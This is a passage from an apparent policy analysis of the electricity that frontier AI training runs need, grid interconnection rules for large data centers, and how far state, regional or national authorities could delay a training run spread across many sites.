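This figure is somewhat above EPRI's estimate of 100 to 150 megawatts for the largest runs of 2025. The two figures come from different evidence, and both are far below the total power OpenAI needed.

None of these estimates shows how final runs divide between pretraining and reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) does report that research driven by AI took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July.

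### From operations to megawatts

Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design performs 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10 GW × (10²⁶ ÷ 5 × 10²⁸) = 20 MW

The table gives the same calculation for runs of other sizes and adds the power that the older H100 chips would need. One H100 performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days at 30 percent of its top speed, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time needs about 38,600 H100s.

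| Operations | Example | Epoch AI's chips (MW) | H100 chips (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | A threshold in the European Union's AI Act | 2 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | A threshold in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework | 20 | 58 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 100 | 290 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | Epoch AI's design | 10,000 | 29,000 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the two legal thresholds governments use to decide which models face extra requirements.

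The run could easily need 40 megawatts instead of 20. Epoch AI's speed figure is roughly what the chips reach with 8-bit numbers, and a lab that trains with 16-bit numbers would need about twice as many chips. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less fully. Denain and Wu assume it runs at 5 to 20 percent of top speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. If half of the 10²⁶ operations were reinforcement learning at 10 percent, the run would also need 40 megawatts, though the lab could put many of the extra chips at other sites. With H100s, the same run would need about 115 megawatts. Each of these power figures would halve if the run took 200 days instead of 100.

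### Anthropic's figure for its 2026 models

Labs usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, many with "considerably less" (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these include some models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

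Kaplan's article treats pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate stages, so it matters which of them the figure covers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN (2026) points to a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It therefore covers the whole final run, but presumably not experiments and failed attempts. It is less clear whether it includes the computing that other models used to produce synthetic data, or the original pretraining when a new model builds on an older one.

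The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he considers 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. By the table's method, a run of that size would take 60 megawatts, or about 170 with H100s. These are an outsider's guesses, and he had to lower several earlier ones after Anthropic's announcement.

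A run of 10²⁶ operations fits in a single site of 20 to 60 megawatts, or a little over 100 if much of the work is inefficient. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 30 times what such a run needs. If a government refused the lab a gigawatt campus, the lab could still train most models of this kind. The refusal would mainly limit the total computing it has for experiments, rollouts and users.

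That limit could still slow a lab down. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which labs find through experiments, and serving users pays for research. But the effect would be slower and less certain than that of stopping a training run, because the lab can spread its experiments and user service over many ordinary sites or rent computing from others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The limit would also have less effect on a lab that follows the leaders. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which methods work can skip much of the experimenting and reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost.

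### If training runs become much larger

Training runs may become much larger. Epoch AI assumes in its design that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by 2030, which is within EPRI's forecast range. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If runs then doubled in size every seven months, at the same rate as the largest data center, they would reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2029.

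Labs also have more and more money to spend on such runs. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's spending is tripling every year.

But money for computing has not gone mainly into larger runs so far. Anthropic's spending rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, yet most of its 2026 models still used less than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Forecasts that extrapolate from the growth of data centers may therefore overstate the growth of single runs.

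Performing Nesov's 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations over 100 days would use about 40 percent of Colossus 2 as it stood in November 2026, so it would not require a new kind of site either.

A 10-gigawatt run might need much less than 10 gigawatts of closely linked chips. If four fifths of the chips generated rollouts and synthetic data, the remaining 2 gigawatts would be about the size of the largest campuses that developers plan to finish by 2028. A lab without access to such a campus would have to divide the learner between sites, and would need fast links between them or have to accept some loss of quality. A government's refusal of a gigawatt site could matter a great deal to such labs by 2030, and governments are already deciding on some of the sites that will be running then.

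## Whether smaller power connections are easier to get

Smaller connections should come faster, mainly because a grid can often absorb a few hundred extra megawatts with equipment it already has, while a load of several gigawatts usually needs new high-voltage lines. Connection rules give smaller sites less of an advantage. Most put every load above 50 or 75 megawatts in one category, so a 300-megawatt site goes through the same procedure as a 3-gigawatt campus.

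### From application to power

A request for a large connection typically goes through five steps. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which required PJM to justify or change how it handles large loads, covers most of them.

1. Application: the developer, or the utility acting for it, states how much power the site needs and how its demand will behave.
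2. Study: engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another line is out of service.
3. Upgrades: the study produces a list of new equipment, with a rough cost and construction time. Some of it, such as the site's own substation, serves only this customer. The rest, called network upgrades, strengthens lines that everyone shares.
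4. Contract: the developer commits to pay for some or all of this equipment, often with a minimum payment in case it uses less power than planned.
5. Energization: the utility switches on the supply, sometimes in stages.

The size of a power connection hardly matters at the first step, the interconnection study. Texas charges a flat study fee of at least $100,000, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer with ten sites would pay at least $1 million, which is very little compared with the billions that data centers cost.

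At the second and third steps, size matters a great deal. The power P that a high-voltage circuit delivers depends on its voltage V and its current I:

P = √3 × V × I

At 230 kilovolts and 1,000 amps, a circuit delivers about 400 megawatts. A 300-megawatt site needs one circuit, plus a second in case the first fails. A 3-gigawatt campus needs eight, plus a spare. In practice, the utility would use fewer lines at a higher voltage, since the same current at 765 kilovolts delivers about 1,300 megawatts. However, most places have no 765-kilovolt line nearby.

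By this count, ten separate 300-megawatt sites need 20 circuits, while one campus with the same total load needs nine. Splitting a campus therefore doesn't reduce the total equipment needed, but it helps because a developer can put small sites where existing circuits have room. If all ten sites are in the same county, the last few will overload much the same lines as the campus would have.

AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's region, forecasts 6.3 gigawatts of new load by 2032, which according to FERC will nearly triple its peak demand. Its current peak must therefore be a little over 3 gigawatts. A 300-megawatt site would add roughly a tenth to that, while a 3-gigawatt campus would nearly double it.

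### Who carries the risk

A utility that builds lines for one customer may lose money if the customer fails. Epoch AI argues that this makes utilities prefer smaller loads in different regions. Utilities worry that demand for AI could fall, or that a young company such as OpenAI could go bankrupt. If the tenant of a 300-megawatt site leaves, the utility has less money tied up in the equipment and can find another customer for the connection more easily than with a larger site.

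Newer contracts shift this risk to the developer. FERC wants grid operators to adopt standard cost recovery agreements, with minimum financial commitments toward upgrades. Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that these agreements would protect other customers from paying for equipment that a data center never uses. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) rates the new large-load tariffs (special prices and contract terms for large power users) as the strongest legal protection now available. As these terms spread, utilities have less reason to turn down a big customer that can afford them. The terms are harder on a young company with little cash, whatever the size of its site.

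Large loads can also disturb the grid. Epoch AI notes that a large cluster's demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts. Some data centers disconnect themselves when the voltage dips, and suddenly losing 3 gigawatts is a much bigger shock than losing 300 megawatts. In July 2026, Texas regulators approved "ride-through" rules on how data centers must behave during such disturbances. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a commission staff member who wrote that the reliability concerns "increase with the interconnection of each new large computational load". On this view, the number of sites matters as well as their size, since ten sites in one area may all disconnect in response to the same dip.

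Synchronous training could add another problem. If the chips pause for each exchange, as in Epoch AI's conservative design, power demand at all 23 sites falls and rises together every five seconds. Each utility would face only a modest swing, but the grid that connects them would have to absorb the combined swing. Batteries can smooth these swings, as can software that keeps the chips busy during the exchange.

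### How long the wait is

Epoch AI writes that requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. A developer that applied in December 2026 would therefore wait until mid-2031, after the date by which Epoch AI projects clusters of 10 gigawatts. All 23 of Epoch AI's sites are above 200 megawatts. If the figure applies to them, splitting the run across 23 sites wouldn't avoid that wait, and the lab would need at least 50 sites to do so.

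But the figure is hard to use because Epoch AI gives no region or period for it, and "processed" could mean the end of the study or the day the power comes on. It may describe past requests well, since Wilson and Li also write about multi-year backlogs, but it is a poor guide to how long a new study will take. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has a 90-day process for large loads. FERC considers 60 to 90 days reasonable for PJM too. Howland reported that PJM proposed in November to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review.

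Construction usually takes longer than the study. One group of companies told FERC that a large new load may take only one or two years to build, which is often faster than a utility can finish conventional network upgrades. It estimated that devices and conductors that increase the capacity of existing lines can often be installed within one to three years. A 300-megawatt site that needs only such improvements could have power about when its buildings are ready. A 3-gigawatt campus that needs a new transmission line probably could not, unless it generated its own power in the meantime. Shortages of transformers and other equipment delay sites of both sizes.

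In some regions a larger request may get an answer sooner. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, has proposed a 120-day study for loads above 200 megawatts that come with new generation in the same zone, usually a single US state. *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026) reported the plan in October. A 150-megawatt site would not qualify, even with its own new power plant. A developer would also have to arrange a power plant for each site it put through the process, which is harder for 23 sites than for one or two.

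### The 23 gas plants

Epoch AI's list of gas plants is the most concrete evidence that medium-sized connections might be available. For each plant, Epoch AI took the maximum output and subtracted the average output in 2024:

spare capacity = maximum output × (1 − capacity factor)

A plant's capacity factor is its actual production over a year as a share of what it could have produced at full power. Rock Springs in Maryland has a capacity factor of only 2 percent, so nearly all of its roughly 795 megawatts count as spare. The 23 plants each have between 307 and 779 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10,031. The run needs 10 gigawatts, so it would fall short if any one plant were unavailable.

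Rock Springs' average output over a year is 2 percent of its capacity, equivalent to 175 hours at full output. That average doesn't show when the grid needs the plant. Rock Springs runs when local demand peaks, so a data center next door would have to share its power just when other customers want it.

Plants that run more often are a bigger problem. If a 600-megawatt plant runs at full power for half the year and stands idle for the rest, the formula gives 300 megawatts of spare capacity. But at any moment the plant has either 600 megawatts to spare or none, so a 300-megawatt data center that relied on it alone would be without power for six months. The rest of the grid could fill some of those gaps, but a connection study would have to determine whether it can do so at a particular substation. Epoch AI itself does not expect these plants to be able to make that much capacity available.

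Some of the 23 plants on the list are also very close together. By Epoch AI's coordinates, two in Georgia are about 300 meters apart and together have 846 megawatts of spare capacity. Two in New Jersey are about a kilometer apart and together have 895 megawatts. Each pair has more spare capacity than Rock Springs, which Epoch AI names as the largest single location. But a utility would probably study each pair as one large load, and the developer would have 21 separate places instead of 23.

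Epoch AI's list includes only plants with a maximum output above 300 megawatts, so it can't show how many places could host 50 or 150 megawatts. There are probably many more of these places than the list includes, since a smaller site needs less spare capacity on each power line.

### Room for loads that accept cuts

Grids have enough capacity to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so some of that capacity is idle most of the time. A data center could use this idle capacity if it agreed to curtailment, a temporary cut in the power it may draw, whenever demand came close to the peak. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much new load the US grid could serve on these terms.

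Duke researchers studied 22 of the largest balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the grid. Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study* reports that they added a constant new load in each area until total demand exceeded what planners were prepared to serve. If the new loads accept cuts averaging 0.25 percent a year, there is room for 76 gigawatts, or about 10 percent of national peak demand. With cuts of 1 percent, there is room for 126 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive.

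A cut of 0.25 percent is equivalent to a complete shutdown for

8,760 hours × 0.0025 ≈ 22 hours a year

Shutting a site down for 22 hours a year gives up as much electricity as cutting its power by a quarter for 88 hours. At Epoch AI's prices, a 300-megawatt site with its servers costs about $7.2 billion. If the owner writes that off over four years, 22 idle hours a year cost about $4.5 million, which is cheap for an AI lab.

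Multi-site training suits such an arrangement if the software can keep running when a site is missing. Suppose 23 sites each shut down for 22 hours a year, all at different times. One site or another is then off for 506 hours, or 5.8 percent of the year. A 100-day run loses almost six days if every site has to stop each time, but only about six hours' worth of computing if the other sites carry on.

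The 76 gigawatts are easier to use with small sites. Divided equally, they come to about 3.5 gigawatts for each balancing authority. A 3-gigawatt campus would take most of that, while a 300-megawatt site would take less than a tenth. Balancing authorities vary greatly in size, though, so a campus too large for a small one might fit easily into PJM.

The Nicholas Institute, the Duke University center that published the study, calls the result a "first-order estimate". The study compares total demand with total capacity in each area, so it can't show whether a particular line or substation has spare capacity. The result also depends on loads cutting their demand when asked, and every data center on the grid would compete for the same spare capacity. PJM alone expects data centers to add 30 gigawatts to its peak between 2024 and 2030.

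Developers also need a contract that rewards flexibility, and many regions don't yet offer one. If the connection study assumes that a data center will draw full power at the peak, it will call for upgrades that a flexible site doesn't need. FERC criticized PJM's rules for not accounting for flexibility. Wilson and Li write that FERC is encouraging grid operators to offer services for loads that can cut their demand, and to offer interim service that gives a site whatever power is available while the utility builds the upgrades. But Howland reported that FERC rejected PJM's plan for compulsory curtailment of large loads that lack matching new generation, partly because the plan appeared discriminatory.

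### Where the thresholds stand

A large-load threshold is the number of megawatts above which a connection falls under stricter rules. A 2025 Texas law sets it at 75 megawatts of total demand at a single site. Above that threshold, a developer must show that it controls the land, provide financial security for each megawatt, and disclose its backup generation and any substantially similar requests. The state's utility commission adopted detailed standards on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission had softened its March proposal by dropping a non-refundable fee and giving projects more time to meet their energization deadlines.

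The federal threshold for large loads has risen. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for loads of 20 megawatts or more, which would pay for all the network upgrades they caused, according to the law firm White & Case. In June 2026 FERC issued separate orders to six grid operators instead of writing one national rule. It suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts for a single site that connects at more than 69 kilovolts and isn't attached to its own power plant, but each operator can propose a different definition. Five of them have submitted reforms, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

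Other countries have set thresholds in the same range. In 2022 the Dutch government barred new data centers that would both cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts, except in two areas.

The table shows how many sites a 10-gigawatt run would need in order to stay below each US threshold.

| Rule | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law | More than 75 MW at a single site | In force | 134 |
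| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW or more at a single site | Grid operators have filed proposals | 201 |
| New York's pause on permits | 50 MW or more | In force for up to a year | 201 |
| Energy Secretary's direction | 20 MW or more | FERC chose 50 MW instead | 501 |

Sites this small have less than the 80 megawatts that Epoch AI's synchronous design needs, so the lab would have to use low-communication training with far more learners than anyone has shown to work well.

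Smaller runs can stay under the thresholds without being split across sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, takes 20 to 60 megawatts. A single site below the Texas threshold could handle it, and with newer chips it would also need less than 50 megawatts. The developer would still need an ordinary connection from the local utility, but the special rules for large loads would not apply.

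### The cost of asking many times

Splitting a campus into several sites multiplies the decisions officials have to make. If each site needs three approvals, for land use, environment and grid connection, 23 sites need about 69. The procedures will also differ, because FERC lets each grid operator set its own definitions and study process.

More applications mean more refusals, but each refusal does less harm. Suppose every site has a 90 percent chance of approval, independent of the others. The chance that all 23 succeed is only

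0.9²³ ≈ 9%

On average, though, the lab gets about 21 sites and 9 gigawatts, enough to finish the same run in 111 days instead of 100. Losing one of Epoch AI's sites would reduce the run's power by 3 to 8 percent. With a single campus at the same odds, the lab has a 10 percent chance of getting no power.

A lab could also apply for more sites than it needs and drop the extra ones later. Grid operators are trying to stop this, because requests for projects that never get built slow down the studies and distort forecasts. FERC suggests a non-refundable application fee, payments that rise at each stage, and disclosure of similar requests for the same customer. In Texas, requests to connect large loads had reached 438 gigawatts by June 2026, almost 90 percent of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*), and 474 gigawatts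 by August. National peak demand is only about 760 gigawatts, judging by Enlit World's percentage, so developers will never build most of these projects. A serious request for 300 megawatts can get stuck behind them as easily as one for 3 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expects permits for building fiber across state lines to be complex to arrange too. This mainly affects synchronous training, since low-communication training and distant rollouts can use rented channels on existing lines.

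Local opposition is harder to avoid by building smaller. A 300-megawatt data center still uses as much electricity as a city, and New York's stricter bill would apply to far smaller sites. Nixon Peabody found that local groups had blocked or delayed $60 billion of investment. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for about 2.5 gigawatts of data centers with their servers, or 6.7 gigawatts of buildings alone. A developer with 23 sites may face such groups at many of them, but if one town refuses, it loses only that site.

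A statewide pause affects every site in the state at once. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The grid operator also delayed Batch Zero, its first study under a new process for large loads (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). A lab waiting for ten connections in Texas would have been no better off that month than a lab waiting for one.

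## What one government can stop when the load is spread

How much a lab loses from an order like the one in Texas depends on the share of its electricity that the authority controls and on whether a training run can continue without the affected sites.

### How long a refusal delays a run

Suppose a run takes T days with all its sites, and an authority withdraws a share s of the power. The remaining chips have to do all the work, so the run takes

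T ÷ (1 − s) days

Losing a tenth of its power makes a 100-day run 11 days longer. Losing half adds 100 days, and losing three quarters adds 300.

Replacement power shortens the delay. If the lab replaces everything it lost R days into the run, the delay is only

s × R days

If an authority withdraws a quarter of the power and the lab can replace it within a month, the run is delayed by about a week. If the lab can't replace it, the loss adds 33 days when it comes at the start of the run and 17 days when it comes halfway through, because only the second half takes longer.

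The lab could reduce the delay further by using smaller batches, since half the computing in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run serves only to finish sooner. Suppose each remaining site keeps processing as many tokens per step as before, and no site takes over the missing ones' work. The batch shrinks, a step takes no longer, and the run needs fewer tokens to reach the same quality. Its length becomes

T × (2 − s) ÷ (2 × (1 − s)) days

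Under the batch-size formula of Bergsma and colleagues, losing a quarter of the power stretches a 100-day training run to 117 days instead of 133. But they worked with far smaller models, so T ÷ (1 − s), which gives the 133 days, is the safer estimate.

A 100-day training run would have to lose about 77 percent of its power before it took 14 or 15 months, the limit EPRI cites for a useful run. An authority that controls a smaller share of the power can delay the run, but not past that limit. Even a one-month delay may matter a great deal to a lab with a close rival, though.

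### Runs that need every site

These formulas assume that training continues when a site is missing. If every site has to take part in every step, losing any one of them stops the run. Suppose there are 23 sites, and each is unavailable 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are available at a given moment is

0.98²³ ≈ 63%

A run that would take 100 days without outages would take 159 days if it needed every site to be available. If it could drop sites, it would keep about 98 percent of its capacity and take 102 days, the same as at a single site with the same reliability. Using more, smaller sites makes the delay worse for a run that needs them all. If the lab used 201 sites of just under 50 megawatts to stay below New York's threshold, all of them would be available at once less than 2 percent of the time.

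If a training run needs every site, small hosts also have as much power over it as large ones. In Epoch AI's scenario, South Carolina has 3.5 percent of the capacity and Illinois has 24 percent, but either could halt the whole run. If the run can continue without some of its sites, South Carolina can delay it by only four days.

Google's elastic system and Decoupled DiLoCo both let a run continue on the remaining chips when some are lost. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports simulations of 1.2 million chips in which at least part of the cluster was training 59 percent of the time with one elastic group of chips, 90 percent with two learners and 99 percent with four. But none of these simulations removed a whole site.

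Even without such software, a small host can stop the training run only temporarily. Once the lab knows that a site is gone for good, it can restart from its last saved copy on the other 22. Repeated short power cuts would do more harm, because each one stops all 23 sites and the lab can't plan around it.

The network can also create veto points. If one site's network equipment loses power along with its chips, Epoch AI's ring becomes a line, and the other sites can still reach each other. If two sites that are not neighbors lose power this way, the ring splits into two groups that cannot reach each other. To prevent that split, the lab would need backup power for the network equipment at each site, or spare cable routes.

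### The 23 plants by state and grid region

Epoch AI gives coordinates for its 23 gas plants, so we can work out who would have authority over the sites next to them. The last column of the table shows, for each state, how long a 100-day run would take if that state alone refused and the run could drop sites.

| US state | Plants | In PJM's region | Spare power (MW) | Share | Length of run (days) |
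|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 6 | 5 | 2,364 | 23.6% | 131 |
| Pennsylvania | 5 | 5 | 2,036 | 20.3% | 125 |
| Georgia | 4 | 0 | 1,709 | 17.0% | 121 |
| Maryland | 2 | 2 | 1,096 | 10.9% | 112 |
| New Jersey | 2 | 2 | 895 | 8.9% | 110 |
| Ohio | 1 | 1 | 702 | 7.0% | 108 |
| Virginia | 1 | 1 | 493 | 4.9% | 105 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 0 | 384 | 3.8% | 104 |
| South Carolina | 1 | 0 | 352 | 3.5% | 104 |

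No state comes close to the 77 percent that would make the run pointless. But 16 of the 23 plants, with 71 percent of the power, are in the region of one grid operator, PJM.

That count comes from several sources. P3 (2026), a group of companies that own power plants in PJM's region, lists the five in Pennsylvania. P3's *Utility-Owned Generation Threatens Competition and Consumer Benefits* (2026) notes that all of New Jersey is in the region. The plants in Maryland, Ohio and Virginia appear in the Department of Energy's *Exhibit A* (2026), a list of PJM plants under a federal emergency order.

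In Illinois, *CEJA Unit Reliability Extensions* (Helm, 2026) lists Calumet, Crete and Rockford II as PJM plants, and Utility Dive reports that Elgin's owner had asked PJM for permission to retire that plant. The same company owns Rocky Road, about 10 kilometers from Elgin, so Rocky Road is almost certainly in PJM's region too. Without Rocky Road, PJM's share would be 67 percent. The remaining Illinois plant is in the neighboring MISO region, according to Hoosier Energy's *Holland Energy Plant* (2018).

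PJM does not operate in Georgia, South Carolina or Wisconsin. GridInfo's *Directory of Power Plants in Georgia* and *Walton County Energy Facility* show that at least three of the four Georgia plants are in the grid area of the utility Southern Company.

Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that total gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make the market just as concentrated. By this measure, the sites in Epoch AI's data are as concentrated as 21 equal sites, but also as concentrated as only 6.4 equal states, 1.8 equal grid regions and one country. Splitting each site into two equal ones in the same state and grid region would double the first number and leave the others unchanged.

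The number of regulators therefore matters more than the number of sites. One national decision could stop all 23 sites of a lab that operates in a single country, but a lab with two equal sites in different countries could lose either one and still finish in 200 days.

### Local, state, regional and national authorities

Sayreville, a borough in New Jersey, probably has the largest share of any local authority. Both of the state's plants are there, so the borough could lengthen the run to 110 days, as much as the whole state could. But a town's refusal is the easiest to get around, since a developer may find land in the next town and connect to the same part of the grid.

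A state's refusal is harder to avoid, and a state can limit the power supply without refusing a data center. According to the Department of Energy's list, Rock Springs and Dickerson in Maryland have limited operating hours, Armstrong in Pennsylvania has a 12-month fuel limit, and Troy in Ohio has a limit on nitrogen oxide emissions. Together these plants account for 2,375 megawatts, almost a quarter of the run's power. To supply the data centers, they would have to run much more often than they do now, and state environmental agencies would probably have to change the plants' permits first. The list also gives Rock Springs a capacity of about 666 megawatts, less than the 779 megawatts that Epoch AI counts as spare.

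PJM's region has enough of the run's power that losing it would stretch the run to 347 days. But PJM is a grid operator, not a government. It works under rules that FERC approves, and it can't turn a lab away because of what the lab trains. The greater risk is a shortage that affects all 16 sites at once. PJM's *Notice of Temporary Continued Operation of Crete Generating Station* (2026) reports that the auction for the year starting in mid-2027 left PJM 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, and that the gap could reach 55 gigawatts within a decade. The 16 sites would draw 7,139 megawatts, which would more than double the 2027 shortfall unless they brought new power plants with them.

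According to a newsletter from the industry group Advanced Energy United, PJM's board proposed in January 2026 that, in a shortage, PJM would cut power to new large loads that bring no generation before using its other emergency measures. FERC has since rejected most of the plan. The cuts would probably have lasted hours rather than months. Each one would have stopped a training run that needed every site, but a run that could drop sites would have continued on the seven outside PJM.

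The US government has jurisdiction over all 23 sites, but it has no general power to refuse a data center. It can intervene quickly in a regional grid through emergency orders. The January 2026 order let PJM call on plants to run beyond their usual permit limits. In 2025 the Energy Department twice delayed the retirement of 760 megawatts at Eddystone in Pennsylvania by 90 days, according to S&P Global's *US DOE orders PJM to keep Constellation plant online*. These orders kept power plants running and did not cut anyone off. To deny a lab sites in all nine states, the government would need a new law or a very different use of its emergency powers.

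This applies to a run that needs ten gigawatts. A run of 10²⁶ operations would fit at any one of the 23 sites, so eight of the nine states could refuse and the run would still finish on time.

### Refusals that come together

Spreading training across sites protects a lab best when the authorities over those sites decide independently. If each authority has a 10 percent chance of refusing power, the lab keeps 90 percent of its power on average whether or not the decisions are independent, but the risk of a very large loss is much higher when they are not.

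| Who decides | Chance that the lab loses more than half its power |
|---|---|
| A separate authority for each site | A few in a million |
| Each US state | 0.6% |
| Each grid region | 10% |
| The national government | 10% |

The figure for grid regions is as high as the national one because PJM's region alone has more than half the power.

In practice, refusals are not independent, because a campaign that succeeds in one town gives the next one a model to copy. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reports that by August 2026 most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers.

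States have been slower than towns to copy each other. Aton found that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York. Maine's legislature had approved a pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. The pause would have covered projects over 20 megawatts, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026), so a 300-megawatt site would have been far above the threshold. For now, the correlation is strong among towns and weak among states, and the 0.6 percent in the table is too low, but perhaps not by much.

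Higher electricity prices could change that. Utility Dive reports that the price PJM pays power plants to be available rose from $29 to nearly $270 per megawatt-day in one auction, across most of its region. Customers in many states paid for the increase, and their governors responded together. Five of them appealed to PJM in a letter announced in the Office of Governor Pritzker's *Governors of Illinois, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, and Delaware Issue Joint Letter*, and PJM's letter about Crete mentions a later statement of principles from 13 governors.

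If Illinois, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland all refused the lab, it would lose 64 percent of its power and a 100-day run would take 276 days. That 176-day delay is more than twice the 78-day total of the delays each state could cause alone. States therefore gain a lot by acting together. But these governors were asking a grid operator for cheaper and more reliable electricity, which is much easier to agree on than turning away investment.

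A state that stays out of such an agreement can attract the projects that the others refuse. The agreement then slows the lab only until states outside it have built replacement sites. If building them takes 90 days, four states with 64 percent of the power can delay the run by 57 days. If it takes more than 276 days, the new sites come too late to help with this run.

The same holds among countries, since a lab can also build abroad. Suppose a lab has half its power in one country, 30 percent in a second and 20 percent in a third. If only the first country refuses to power the run, a 100-day run takes 200 days. If the first two refuse, it takes 500 days, and the lab would do better to wait for new sites in the third. Allied governments could therefore stop a very large run that none of them could stop alone, but only if they include nearly every country that can supply a lot of power and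 chips quickly.

### Refusing a site before or after construction

A government can refuse a site more easily before construction, when the developer has spent little and no one has jobs or tax revenue there to lose. New York's pause is a refusal of this kind. But an early refusal also gives the lab time to apply elsewhere before it has bought chips for the site. If the lab finds a replacement by the time the run starts, the refusal doesn't delay the run.

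Withdrawing power from a finished site does a lab much more harm. At Epoch AI's prices, 2,364 megawatts of data centers in Illinois would cost about $57 billion, including $35 billion for servers. The lab could move the servers to another state, but only if it had buildings and power ready there. The threat weakens as a training run nears its end. If Illinois cut the power on day 90 of a 100-day run, the run would take only three days longer. The cut could still disrupt the next run and any experiments at those sites.

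A government that acts this late also has more to lose. It gives up tax revenue and frightens other investors, and the owner may be able to claim damages under compensation law.

Illinois has already tried to close existing power plants. Helm explains that the state's Climate and Equitable Jobs Act requires certain fossil-fuel plants to cut their emissions to zero by January 1, 2030, which effectively means closing. But the law lets a plant stay open if the regional grid operator finds that the grid needs it. The grid operator PJM has used this exception to keep about 5,450 megawatts of capacity running longer, including the Calumet, Crete and Rockford II plants on Epoch AI's list. PJM had estimated that losing Crete and the other Illinois plants due to close would require more than $700 million in grid upgrades. Crete's owner agreed in July 2026 to keep it running until at least May 2031.

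Such a rule would help a data center much less. The grid operator defended these plants because the grid would be weaker without them, whereas switching off a data center frees power for other users. A state that wanted to shut down a lab's site would therefore face resistance mainly from the owner, its customers and the courts.

### What changes for a joint project

A government that denies a lab power could give that power to a joint project instead. If Illinois did this with its 2,364 megawatts, the lab would finish its run in 131 days and the joint project would need 424 days for the same run. If the joint project got all the power in PJM's region, it would finish in 141 days and the lab would need 347. If total power is fixed, the joint project finishes first only when it gets more than half, and no single state in Epoch AI's scenario has that much.

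A government can more easily give the project priority for new power, for instance by processing its permits first or leasing it public land. This works however widely the lab has spread its load.

A joint project can also spread its training over several countries. Each member would offer ordinary sites instead of competing to host one giant campus. With low-communication training, the sites could connect over rented cables between continents. The project could start when the first sites were ready and add others during the run. Private labs lose an advantage because the techniques that let them avoid a reluctant host also let a group of governments pool more electricity than any one member could supply.

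Spreading the project also protects its members from each other. If the whole project is at one site, the host country can stop it. If n members supply equal amounts of power and the training can drop sites, one member's departure at the start stretches a run to

T × n ÷ (n − 1) days

With five members, a 100-day run would take 125 days. With ten, it would take 111.

A member that leaves a joint training run may take a copy of the AI model with it. In data parallelism and low-communication training, every site has a full copy of the parameters. One of five members could leave halfway through a 100-day run and finish it alone in another 250 days, working at a fifth of the original speed. The other members would have no technical way to stop it.

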